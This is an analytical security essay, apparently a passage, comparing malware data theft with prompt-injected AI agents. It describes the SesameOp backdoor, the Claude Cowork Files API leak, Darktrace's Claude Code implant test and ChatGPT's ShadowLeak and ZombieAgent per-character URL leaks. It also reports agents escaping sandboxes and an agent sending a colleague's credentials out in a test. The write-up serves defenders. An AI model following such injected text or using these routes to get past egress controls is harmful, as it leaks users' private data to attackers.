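# Where the malware exfiltration analogy fails for prompt-injected AI agents

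## How malware and a hijacked AI agent send data out

Data exfiltration is the movement of data out of a system to someone who should not have it. The familiar cause is malware, software that an attacker gets onto a victim's machine. Defenders have decades of practice against it, and much of that practice consists of egress controls, which are rules they enforce on outbound requests to limit what may leave a system. An allowlist permits requests only to listed destinations. Analysts watch traffic for odd connections. Data loss prevention (DLP) software searches outbound content for patterns of sensitive data, such as card numbers.

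AI agents have added another way to lose data. An agent is a program in which a large language model reads material, picks a next step and carries it out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent can sometimes redirect it by prompt injection, in which the model reads the text as material for its task but follows it as an instruction. An agent is hijacked when it acts on an attacker's injected instructions. Defenders tend to apply the rules they use for malware to hijacked agents. How well those rules fit depends on how similar the ways malware and hijacked agents send data out are.

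### Malware: the attacker's code and the attacker's route

The attacker first gets code to run on the machine through an attachment, a stolen password or a software flaw. The code collects the data its author wanted, such as saved passwords, documents and the tokens that keep a user logged in. It compresses the data, usually encrypts it, and sends it along a channel, meaning any path by which information reaches an outside observer. The author chose the channel while writing the program, and it is often a plain upload to a server whose address is in the code. A careful author adds fallbacks, such as spare addresses, a formula that generates new domain names, or a covert channel, which uses something never meant for communication. For instance, stolen data can leave inside the lookups that translate domain names into network addresses.

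Many attackers also keep a command and control connection, through which they send orders to the malware and receive results. This connection makes malware flexible, because if a defender blocks one route, a person at the other end can notice and send instructions for another. But defenders can look for the connection, and a program that contacts the same unfamiliar server every few minutes leaves a recognisable pattern. To avoid detection, attackers hide the traffic in services that the network already permits, such as file-sharing sites or, with the SesameOp backdoor, an AI provider's programming interface.

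### A hijacked agent: the vendor's code and the attacker's words

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction from a stranger. The assistant's software, which the vendor wrote and the company approved, loads that message into the model's input beside the employee's request. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, and that the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it searches the mailbox with the employee's credentials and puts what it finds into an outbound action, such as an email, a web request, an image to load from a remote server or a link for the employee to click.

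An attacker who hijacks an AI agent doesn't install anything. The attacker provides only text that states a goal, and the agent supplies the code, the access and the connection. This is less certain to work than malware, because the same text can succeed once and fail the next time.

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", identified three conditions for this kind of theft, which he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data, and removing any one prevents the theft, at least in principle. His example of a tool that combines all three is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried private data out.

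He also listed how vendors fixed the leaks that researchers reported to them, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. They almost always blocked the route the data took out, because they had no dependable way to stop a model from following the injected text. This is egress control, and it is the best practical argument for continuing to use the methods of malware defense. It works less well for people who build an agent from several vendors' tools, because no single vendor can then block every route.

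### What each control sees

Take one request. An agent fetches a page from a permitted website, and the URL ends in a customer's account number.

A network firewall can detect the source and destination addresses, usually the hostname, and the volume and timing of the traffic. It cannot read the account number, because TLS encrypts the rest of the URL. The request therefore looks like ordinary traffic to an approved site, and a dozen extra characters are too few to make its volume unusual.

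A proxy that decrypts TLS sits between the machine and the website and sees the full URL and the content. The company makes this possible by configuring its machines to trust the proxy's certificate. DLP software can run at this point, and it would catch the account number if the number were still in a recognisable form. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in attacks on office assistants, where the model encodes sensitive data in its output and so gets it past the organisation's exfiltration controls. Malware authors also encode the data they steal. In both cases, the proxy sees more than the firewall does but can miss encoded data.

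An application-layer control is a check inside the product that examines the whole request, including the full URL, before the product sends it. It can also determine whether the user typed the URL, a search returned it, a fetched page contained it, or the model put it together. In the example, the proxy and the product both have the account number, but only the product can detect that the URL appeared nowhere until the model wrote it, and only if its vendor built it to track where URLs come from.

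Companies have inspected full URLs at decrypting proxies for years, so an AI product that sees the whole URL should be compared with those proxies rather than with a firewall. The product can add provenance and the rest of the conversation to what a proxy already sees.

Where an agent runs matters as much as which security control a company uses. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide published by the security company Sophos, considers endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors the programs, files and connections on a machine. If injected text leads an agent to run an attacker's code, EDR can flag the behaviour without interpreting the prompt. EDR is weak when the agent runs on a vendor's servers, because the customer does not own the machine. The customer's firewall and proxy are also weak when the request never crosses the customer's network.

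Freestone (2026), an executive at the data security vendor Kiteworks, claims in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that traditional security tools detect nothing wrong when a hijacked agent sends data out. That claim is too broad. McKerchar notes that existing tools can detect an agent's large uploads, connections to newly registered domains, and known credential formats in its outbound traffic. Freestone's claim is stronger when a small amount of data leaves in a routine-looking request to an approved service.

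### The case for the malware analogy

Brodt and colleagues, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, make the fullest argument that defenders should treat these attacks as malware. Their January 2026 paper proposes the name "promptware" for prompts that an attacker engineers to behave like malware inside an application built on a language model. The paper divides an attack into seven stages. Initial access is the injection. Privilege escalation overcomes the model's trained refusals, and reconnaissance reveals what the application can reach. Persistence keeps the instructions in memory or stored documents, command and control lets the attacker change them later, and lateral movement spreads them to other systems. The last stage, actions on objective, includes data theft.

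The framing works well for cases such as Morris II, which is hard to describe without the vocabulary of worms. Researchers demonstrated it in March 2024, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter essay under the same title, recounts the attack. An email carrying the injected instructions stayed in the victim's mailbox. When the assistant later drafted new messages, it copied the instructions and private data into them, and the recipients' assistants could then become infected too.

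In Brodt and colleagues' table of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, 22 reached four or five stages (the abstract gives "at least twenty-one") and none reached more. The most important count for egress is the number with command and control that worked through prompts, which was only two. In one, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it fetch new instructions from GitHub issues. In the other, Microsoft Copilot kept requesting new prompts from the attacker's server. Some other attacks used the injection to run code and then installed conventional malware, at which point the malware rules apply directly.

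Most of the remaining cases had no operator's connection to detect, so a defender who relied mainly on spotting regular check-ins with an unfamiliar server would have found little. According to the paper, attackers often fix the later steps in advance for one particular application, so a theft may need no communication with the attacker. The figure may understate how often criminals would set up long-term control, since a researcher who wants to prove that data can leave doesn't need it.

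The other part of the case is about where to put the defences. McKerchar recalls that about a decade ago security teams gave up trying to prevent all malware from running and began to "assume breach", which meant expecting some attacks to get in and working to limit the damage. He recommends the same for agents, accepting that an attacker will control the model and placing the controls outside it. Filters for injections keep failing against attackers who adapt, and *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) likewise says that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

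Some of his controls come straight from malware defence, such as the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. He has had to rework others. Hiding a password from the model is a sound start, but the agent still writes the web request, so a hijacked agent can direct the request to the attacker's server, and a helper program will attach the password. He therefore proposes tools with a fixed form, where the agent picks an operation and fills in values while a separate program holds the password and makes the call. He acknowledges that a strict allowlist could remove external communication from the trifecta but would also stop an agent from browsing or trying a new service, which is often why people use agents.

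The security vendor Kodem, in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, praises the promptware paper for treating the compromise of an agent as a failure of the whole system, but faults it for relying too heavily on the malware analogy and specifying too little about the architecture that would prevent harm. Kodem recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, which is close to the "assume breach" principle. The complaint about detail is fair for egress. Brodt and colleagues cover exfiltration as an objective in two sentences, which mostly restate Willison's trifecta. A defender can't determine from their framework whether an allowlist will prevent exfiltration.

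### How much injection there is in the wild

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion public web pages a month. Its researchers matched pages against known injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion aimed at AI search, or attempts to keep agents away. Only a few aimed to steal data, and these were crude. The example the researchers discuss was a website author's experiment. They saw no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

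Google also reported that the malicious category, which includes attempts to destroy files as well as steal data, grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage is hard to interpret without the underlying count. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It cannot include private email or shared documents, which carry many of the demonstrated attacks on office assistants, so finding few attacks on the public web is weak evidence about how many reach a company's inboxes.

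A larger academic search supports the same conclusion. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 URLs. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 percent, for smaller models reading plain text. That rate is for crude text not aimed at a particular product, so it should not reassure anyone facing an attacker who has studied one product and written an injection for it.

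Neither search shows data leaving a real victim's system. Freestone cites Google's report as evidence that attackers are already turning agents against production systems and stealing data, but Google's researchers counted text on pages and did not observe thefts. Most known leaks are demonstrations. In Brodt and colleagues' collection, every case that ends in stolen data came from a researcher or a security company. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four more research teams that broke agents within ten days in July 2026.

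A few incidents have occurred outside research. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security says it found a file on a customer's machine that told the AI agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before serious damage, but it could not establish how the file got there. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's own service was answering some of his queries with instructions to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text asked for his login name, the agent's instructions and the tools it could use. The company called it a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba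 Cloud's own domain, so an allowlist could not have blocked the instructions without also blocking the service the developer was using.

Security incidents involving agents are fairly common, but often they are not data leaks caused by injected text. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* covers a roundup for the third quarter of 2026. The leading cases were agents that broke into outside systems during evaluations and malware that spread through software packages, and none is described as a leak of this kind.

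### Four claimed differences

People who doubt the analogy make four separate claims about hijacked agents. Each has a version that is clearly true and a stronger version that needs evidence.

Some compare a prompt-injected agent to a deceived employee, because injected text can persuade it to use whatever tools it has to create a route for the data, whereas a malware author has to build the route. Whether a particular case differs from malware in this way depends on who chose the route. If the attacker's text named the exact address and the exact form of the request, the attacker designed the channel much as a malware author would, even though the theft began with persuasion.

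They say that an agent can reason around a rule. McKerchar mentions agents that could not finish a task inside a sandbox and worked out an escape. Malware also gets past blocks, using fallbacks in its code or new orders from a human operator. An agent would differ by finding the alternative itself, without a connection to the attacker that a defender could cut. A case would show this only if the agent was blocked first and then found a second route that nobody had supplied.

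Malware has long sent data out through permitted services, so a hijacked agent's use of legitimate tools does little by itself to distinguish it from malware. A better distinction is that malware uploading to an approved site is still an unfamiliar program, whereas a hijacked agent may use the same program, account and destination that it used for legitimate work an hour earlier.

The remaining claim is that an agent's controls can inspect whole requests in context, which favours the defender. A proxy has the URL, while the product can also have the user's request and everything the model read before the agent sent its own request. How much this helps depends on what the vendor does with the information and how far anyone can trust the context, since the attacker wrote part of it. For example, a URL copied from a fetched page has a clear origin but may still be the attacker's.

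## Two leaks through approved AI provider domains: the SesameOp backdoor and Claude Cowork

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers described two leaks that each sent data to the application programming interface (API) of a large AI company. An API lets other programs use a service, and many networks already permit traffic to the APIs of such companies. One leak involved SesameOp, a backdoor, which is malware that gives an attacker lasting access to a machine. The other was a demonstration in which a document hijacked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Because the data took almost the same route in both cases, comparing them helps isolate what changes when an agent takes the place of malware.

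### SesameOp: orders and results in an OpenAI account

Microsoft's incident response team found SesameOp in July 2025, while investigating an intrusion that had gone on for several months. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025), the attackers had altered some Visual Studio utilities, which programmers use, to load a malicious library. The investigators looked for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries, and this led them to the backdoor. They found it through a change on the machine rather than through its network traffic. Microsoft concluded that the purpose was long-term espionage.

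The SesameOp backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants, as a place outside the network where the attackers could leave orders and pick up results. Its configuration contained an API key, a secret string that identifies the account a request belongs to, for an account the attackers controlled. Developers who use the service can save an assistant with a name, a description and instructions, and can store messages alongside it. The attackers and the backdoor exchanged orders and results through these text fields.

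On first contact, the backdoor created a storage entry named after the infected machine. It then read the account's list of assistants. An assistant's one-word description indicated whether to wait or to collect an order, and its instructions field contained the location of the message with the order. The backdoor fetched the message, deleted it from the account, decrypted the order and ran it on the infected machine. It then posted the result as a new message and added an assistant whose description marked the result as ready.

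The review of the account found only limited API calls and no use of OpenAI's models. Any permitted service that stores customers' text could have served the same purpose, so SesameOp belongs with the older malware that hid its traffic in file-sharing sites. It compressed and encrypted the results before sending them, so DLP software on a proxy that decrypts TLS would have found only scrambled text.

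Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, which disabled the API key and the account. Microsoft does not regard the case as a vulnerability, because the attackers misused functions that OpenAI had deliberately built into the API. To help other defenders, Microsoft published a search query that lists the programs on a company's machines that connect to api.openai.com, with the number of devices and days for each. A program with no reason to contact OpenAI would stand out on that list.

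### Claude Cowork: an upload with the attacker's key

Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as a research preview for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The VM can reach a folder of files that the user provides, but not the rest of the user's disk. An allowlist restricts the VM's network traffic to a few domains. The list included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot function without it.

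Two days after the release, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed how an attacker could get files past that list. In the demonstration, the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file of a kind people share online. The file looks like a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches Claude a task, but it also contains hidden text. When the victim asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill, the hidden text leads Claude to upload one of them to Anthropic's Files API, which stores documents that developers want Claude to work on. The text includes the attacker's API key, so the document goes into the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork doesn't ask for approval at any point. The attacker can then question Claude about the document, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

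Willison (2026), in a 14 January note titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, points out that the allowlist was meant to help protect users from this kind of theft.

PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, a malicious integration guide led the stronger Opus 4.5 to upload customer records by the same route, so the attack is not limited to an old version of Haiku, contrary to one comment on the forum Hacker News. Another commenter asked whether the attack counts as prompt injection when the user has supplied a file that Claude is supposed to read as instructions. That is a fair question about the skill file, but an earlier version of the attack needed only an ordinary document that the user wanted summarised.

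Security researcher Johann Rehberger had published that version in October 2025 in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The post concerns the feature that lets Claude run code during a chat. Its default network setting was labeled "Package managers only", which suggests that Claude could reach only sites where programmers download software, but the first entry on the list of allowed domains was api.anthropic.com. In Rehberger's demonstration, a document led Claude to retrieve the user's last conversation, save it as a file and upload it to his account through the Files API, which accepted up to 30 MB at a time. Claude often refused, and he needed many attempts to find a version of the attack that worked reliably.

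Anthropic's first response was poor. Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October, and within an hour Anthropic closed the report as out of scope, saying it considered the leak a model safety issue. On 30 October it reversed itself, confirming that such leaks were in scope and blaming a process error. Rehberger had meanwhile proposed fixing the leak by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

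The route was still open when Cowork came out. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it, and was advising Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and watch for suspicious actions. Cowork never asked for approval of the upload, so office workers would have had to notice it themselves. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic had confirmed plans to update the VM and how it interacts with the API. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the leak and a completed fix.

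### What changed and what stayed the same

SesameOp's author wrote the whole procedure in advance, including when to wait, how to fetch commands and how to encrypt the result. In the Cowork case, the attacker wrote text that named the service and supplied the key, and Claude turned it into a working request. The attacker chose the channel in both cases, so Cowork is not an example of an agent inventing its own exfiltration route. The Cowork attacker did have less to do, because one upload completed the theft without command and control.

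In both cases, the attackers also supplied the key, which an investigator could find in the backdoor's configuration or the document's hidden text. The key identifies an account that the provider can disable. Some Hacker News commenters considered the key a weakness of the Cowork attack because it would identify the attacker. Disabling the account stops further uploads but does not recover a file that the attacker has already downloaded.

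An allowlist that included the provider's domain would have let both leaks through. The company that SesameOp infected could have blocked api.openai.com on every machine that didn't need OpenAI, or allowed only certain programs to connect, but a Cowork user can't block api.anthropic.com without disabling Cowork. Similarly, Microsoft's query works on SesameOp because the wrong program is making the connection, but it can't distinguish a Cowork leak this way because Cowork is supposed to contact Anthropic routinely.

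The Cowork demonstration sent its file without SesameOp's layers of encryption, so content inspection by a decrypting proxy with DLP software might have recognised the personal data in it. But Cowork's model runs on Anthropic's servers, so whenever Cowork reads a document for the user, it sends the contents to the same domain. A rule that flagged the stolen loan estimate would probably also flag the user's legitimate request for a summary of it. The clearest difference between the two requests was which account the key belonged to.

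SesameOp left a lot of evidence on the machine. Microsoft's investigators found the altered developer tools, an encoded copy of the backdoor, and a marker file and an error log in a temporary folder. The Cowork attack installed nothing. The user still has the malicious document, and anyone who expands the entry for that command in the session display can see the upload, but they would have to know which session to open. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that Anthropic leaves Cowork activity out of its audit logs, its Compliance API and its data exports on every plan. Anthropic does let administrators retrieve Cowork event logs afterwards, but says these don't replace live monitoring. Endpoint detection software cannot monitor activity inside the VM. Even a complete log might not help much because, as Anthropic notes, when injected text has led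 an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful and authorised API call.

When OpenAI disabled the account, it cut off one group of attackers. Another group with another key could have used the Assistants API the same way until OpenAI retired it, which it planned to do in August 2026. Anthropic's fix applied to every attacker who relied on a foreign key, and Anthropic could make it because it had built both the agent's VM and the API. OpenAI had no software on the machines that SesameOp infected, so it had nowhere to put an equivalent check.

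### An allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a destination filter. The Cowork leak led it to recommend treating each entry as a capability grant, because allowing access to a domain also allows use of every function it offers. When Anthropic allowed api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could call the model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

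A defender reviewing an allowlist therefore has to ask whether each site lets a visitor store or publish something, and who can read it afterwards. A reputable owner and a valid certificate are reasons to trust what comes from a site, but they show little about what a visitor can do there. Many sites for downloading software packages also accept packages from the public, and a Hacker News commenter warned that a hijacked agent could publish its user's code that way. Rehberger suspected that other domains on Claude's default list would permit similar leaks. Even a download can leak information if it changes something outsiders can see, such as the public download counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

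A destination filter is still worth having. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from its own user, so the model had little basis for treating it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outbound request or keeping the credentials out of reach. An allowlist that didn't include the outside address would have blocked the request.

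A decrypting proxy could allow requests to the model but block uploads to the Files API. That would have stopped PromptArmor's demonstration, but data could still leak in the text of a model request sent with the attacker's key, which would place the request in the attacker's account. Rehberger considered leaking data through ordinary chat requests before deciding that the Files API was more effective. A rule restricting which accounts can receive data would cover both methods.

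### Why Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine

Anthropic's fix is a rule of that kind. When a Cowork session starts, the VM receives a temporary token with limited permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's other credentials, which stay in the computer's own password store, outside the VM. A proxy inside the VM now intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry that VM's token. If injected text supplies a different key, the proxy rejects the request before it leaves the VM.

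The proxy also blocks certain headers, the lines of information sent with a web request, because they would let Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Without this rule, code in the VM might use a valid token to send data onward through those servers.

The proxy only compares the credential on the request with the one that the session received. It doesn't have to recognise an attack, or determine whether the document is sensitive or whether the instruction was the user's, so a more persuasive injection will not help the attacker. This is a simple form of provenance check, applied to a key instead of a URL.

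Anthropic's servers already verify every key, but they could not enforce such a rule because they had no way to tell that the upload came from another user's VM. The attacker's key was valid, so the upload looked like a customer storing a file in their own account, which is what the Files API is for. According to Anthropic, its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other API client, and a request's origin can be determined only at the VM. Network addresses would be a poor substitute, because everyone in an office may share one address while using different accounts.

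The fix covers only traffic to Anthropic's API, not the functions of other approved domains. It also applies only to code that runs in the VM. For reliability, Anthropic has moved the main program that directs the agent out of the VM, along with the local connectors through which Cowork uses other software. A connector that can send messages therefore needs its own controls.

Anthropic also notes that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. That lesson counts somewhat against the new check, which is more custom code in the same position. The check also runs inside the VM it restricts, so it could be vulnerable to code that gains full control of the VM. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's operating system and would survive such a takeover.

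### Companies already had a version of this control

Employers had this problem long before AI agents. An employee allowed to use Microsoft 365 at work can sign in with a personal account and upload company files to it, and a firewall will detect only traffic to Microsoft. Cloud providers responded with tenant restrictions. A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service, and the restriction limits people on a company's network to tenants the company has approved. Trend Micro's *Adding tenancy restriction* describes the Microsoft 365 version as a way to ensure people use only accounts from the corporate domain.

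Anthropic offers the same control for Claude. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company's proxy decrypts each request to Anthropic and adds a header that lists the approved organisations. Anthropic's servers refuse the request if the organisation behind the login or API key isn't on the list. Anthropic tells administrators to make the proxy overwrite this header on every request, instead of adding it only when it is absent. Otherwise, a hijacked agent or malware could send its own header naming the attacker's organisation.

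This design shows that Anthropic's explanation of why its servers could not make the check applies only to unlabelled requests. If a trusted device on the sender's side labels a request with the accounts it may use, the server can enforce the rule. Under a tenant restriction, the company labels the request and the provider enforces the rule, while Cowork's proxy does both inside the VM.

In principle, a tenant restriction would have stopped the Cowork leak at a company that used one. The restriction covers api.anthropic.com and applies to API keys as well as logins, so Anthropic would have refused the attacker's key. The company would need an eligible account and a proxy that decrypts the VM's traffic. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which describes the equivalent control in its service for government agencies, says the restriction applies only to traffic that passes through the proxy.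 Someone using Cowork at home has no such proxy and depends on Anthropic to build the check into the product.

SesameOp would have been harder to stop this way. The backdoor used the machine's default web proxy unless its author had specified another, so a company's proxy might well have handled its traffic. But OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a header that determines which workspaces a person may use when logging in to ChatGPT. A change log of Microsoft's documentation, *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), lists that header for chatgpt.com and its subdomains. SesameOp sent its requests to api.openai.com with an API key and never logged in to ChatGPT, so a company could have restricted its employees' ChatGPT accounts as OpenAI advised without blocking the backdoor's requests.

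Defenders against insiders had therefore already learned that an approved domain may contain accounts they don't approve of, and they had a working control for it in tenant restrictions. Anthropic's capability grant extends that lesson from accounts to functions. The Cowork case mostly changes where the control has to go. Tenant restrictions were developed for employees on a company network, but an agent's vendor now has to build the same protection into the product for customers who have no network team. Rehberger had asked for this protection about seven months before Anthropic described the fix.

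### When the stolen key belongs to the victim

Both the session proxy and the tenant restriction work by rejecting a foreign account, but an attacker who has stolen the victim's own credentials doesn't need one. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports a later laboratory test of this case, from November 2026, by the security company Darktrace. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already compromised a developer's machine and found the developer's Claude credentials on it. They then used Claude Code as the working part of their malware.

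They used memory stores for command and control. These are text files in a customer's Anthropic workspace that let agents keep information between sessions. One file recorded check-ins, another held the next job and a third received the results. This resembles SesameOp's mailbox, but with a language model at the victim's end, so the operator could write an objective in plain English and leave Claude Code to work out the steps. In nine jobs on a simulated corporate network, the agent mapped the network, gained access to shared files and uploaded a 1 GB file in three pieces through the Files API. After the initial setup, every order and result passed through api.anthropic.com.

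A tenant restriction would have allowed all of this, because the key belonged to the company's own organisation. Microsoft's method of listing programs by destination would also have flagged nothing, since Claude Code normally contacts Anthropic. Although SesameOp and the Darktrace test are both malware, a tenant restriction could in principle stop SesameOp but would miss the Darktrace test. It also stops the Cowork leak, which came from a hijacked agent. For this control, who owns the key matters more than whether malware or an injected agent sent the request.

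The test was narrower than its headline suggests. It began with a compromised machine, which endpoint software might detect, and Darktrace had not seen the technique in real attacks. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform, although Tim Bazalgette, the company's chief AI officer, said that OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload function. Darktrace's *Living off the AI* presents the method as a new form of "living off the land", the practice of attacking with tools already on the victim's system.

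Bazalgette mainly advises making the stolen credential less useful. A standard API key could reach the memory stores, but credentials issued through OAuth, a login system that gives a program limited access without a permanent key, could not. He recommends OAuth where the platform supports it, and short-lived, narrowly scoped keys where it doesn't. This follows from the idea of a capability grant, since a key's permissions limit what its holder can do through an approved domain.

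For detection, Darktrace recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with its own history, including the programs it launches and the ratio of data sent to data received. Darktrace sells behavioural monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the other signals in its test were normal. Such monitoring should catch a 1 GB upload from a coding agent, but the single loan estimate in PromptArmor's demonstration would be much easier to miss among the documents that Cowork sends to Anthropic in an ordinary day.

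## ChatGPT and the check on whole web addresses

Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks whose key a request carries, but a request for an ordinary web page usually has no key, and its URL can contain the stolen data. Websites normally log the URL of every page a visitor requests, so an attacker who owns a site only has to get an agent to open a URL on that site with a secret in it, and then read the log. OpenAI has been trying to stop this leak in ChatGPT since 2023. Its early checks relied heavily on the domain, and the later ones examine the complete URL.

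### Trusting the domain

The first version of the leak used images. ChatGPT could display an image from another website by writing the image's address into an answer, and the user's browser would then request the image from that site. In April 2023 Rehberger told OpenAI that injected text could make ChatGPT put parts of a conversation into such an address. He reported the same flaw to Microsoft, which in May stopped Bing Chat from loading these images.

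OpenAI introduced its first defence in December 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT website began sending image addresses to a validation service called url_safe and displayed an image only if the service approved its address. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, found that nine passed, and leaked the word "hi" in two requests. The iPhone app didn't have the check yet. Willison (2023), in a note with the same title, called the fix half-baked because OpenAI was checking images one at a time when it could have blocked all images from outside domains.

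*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, reports that the check passed every address on the bing.com domain. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to other sites. Nobody can alter these links to add data, so Tenable's researchers had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and used the resulting links to spell out private information. They had reported the flaw in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) records five unanswered requests for an update between January and March 2025 and lists the flaw as unresolved.

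Rehberger found that addresses under windows.net also passed the check. Microsoft rents out storage on that domain, and customers can read the log of requests to their own storage. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he demonstrated ChatGPT sending a user's recent conversations to an account he had opened there. The same weakness let files leave Cowork through api.anthropic.com. Rehberger dates OpenAI's fix for the attacks he demonstrated to around August 2025.

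### ShadowLeak and requests from OpenAI's own servers

An image leak passes through the user's browser, so a company has a chance to detect or block it. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI about a leak that didn't involve the browser. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts.

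In Radware's demonstration, the attacker sends the victim an email with instructions in invisible text. Later the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's email. The agent reads the attacker's message, finds an employee's name and address in another email, adds them to a URL on the attacker's server, and opens that URL. The victim never has to open the attacker's email or click a link.

The agent refused Radware's more direct attempts. In the version that worked every time, the model encoded the name and address before adding them to the URL, and Radware believes this made them look like a harmless string to OpenAI's later checks. The attacker specified the server and the form of the request, so in ShadowLeak, as in ordinary malware, the attacker designed the channel.

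ShadowLeak resembles malware much less in where its outgoing request came from. Deep Research's browsing tool runs in OpenAI's cloud, so one of OpenAI's servers contacted the attacker while the victim's computer exchanged its usual encrypted traffic with ChatGPT. OpenAI and the attacker had records of the request, but the company's firewall had nothing to log, and a decrypting proxy or endpoint software would not have seen it either. Malware on an employee's laptop has to use a connection that starts on a machine the company can monitor.

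The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes a Radware spokesperson who said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. This is weak reassurance, because Radware's researchers also said a business customer would find such a leak nearly impossible to detect.

Radware suggests that companies strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but expects this to be of limited use. It prefers continuous monitoring of whether an agent's actions still match the user's goal. Radware was testing a product for protecting agents at the time. A customer could monitor ChatGPT this way only if OpenAI let the customer see the agent's actions as they happened.

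OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. Radware had found no restriction on the URLs the agent could open directly, even though url_safe had been restricting images for more than a year. OpenAI had since built a second tool that could leak the same data. Rehberger later called this a continuing risk, because developers may not know they should use a good check that their company already has.

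### One prepared URL for each character

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from changing URLs. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open a URL only exactly as provided and would not add anything to it, even when instructed to. This rule blocked ShadowLeak, which depended on the agent adding the stolen details to the attacker's URL.

On 26 September 2025 Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, reported a way to leak data without breaking the rule. The attacker's email supplies a complete URL for each letter, each digit and the space. The agent finds the sensitive text and opens the URLs that spell it out, one character at a time. The attacker reads the text from the server's log. Since requests can arrive in the wrong order, Radware also prepared numbered versions of each URL so that the log would show each character's position.

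This attack conveys private information through which URLs the agent opens, though no single URL contains anything private. Rehberger had tried the same idea against url_safe almost two years earlier, and Tenable had used it with Bing's links.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Radware didn't explain in its timeline what OpenAI changed.

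Radware also got ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions in its memory, so the leak continued in later conversations. One saved instruction was to read an email from the attacker and follow it. An attacker could presumably have changed the instructions by sending a new email, which would make the victim's inbox a form of command and control. A company could look for those instructions in its incoming email, although it could not detect the stolen data going out.

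### How the public-index check works

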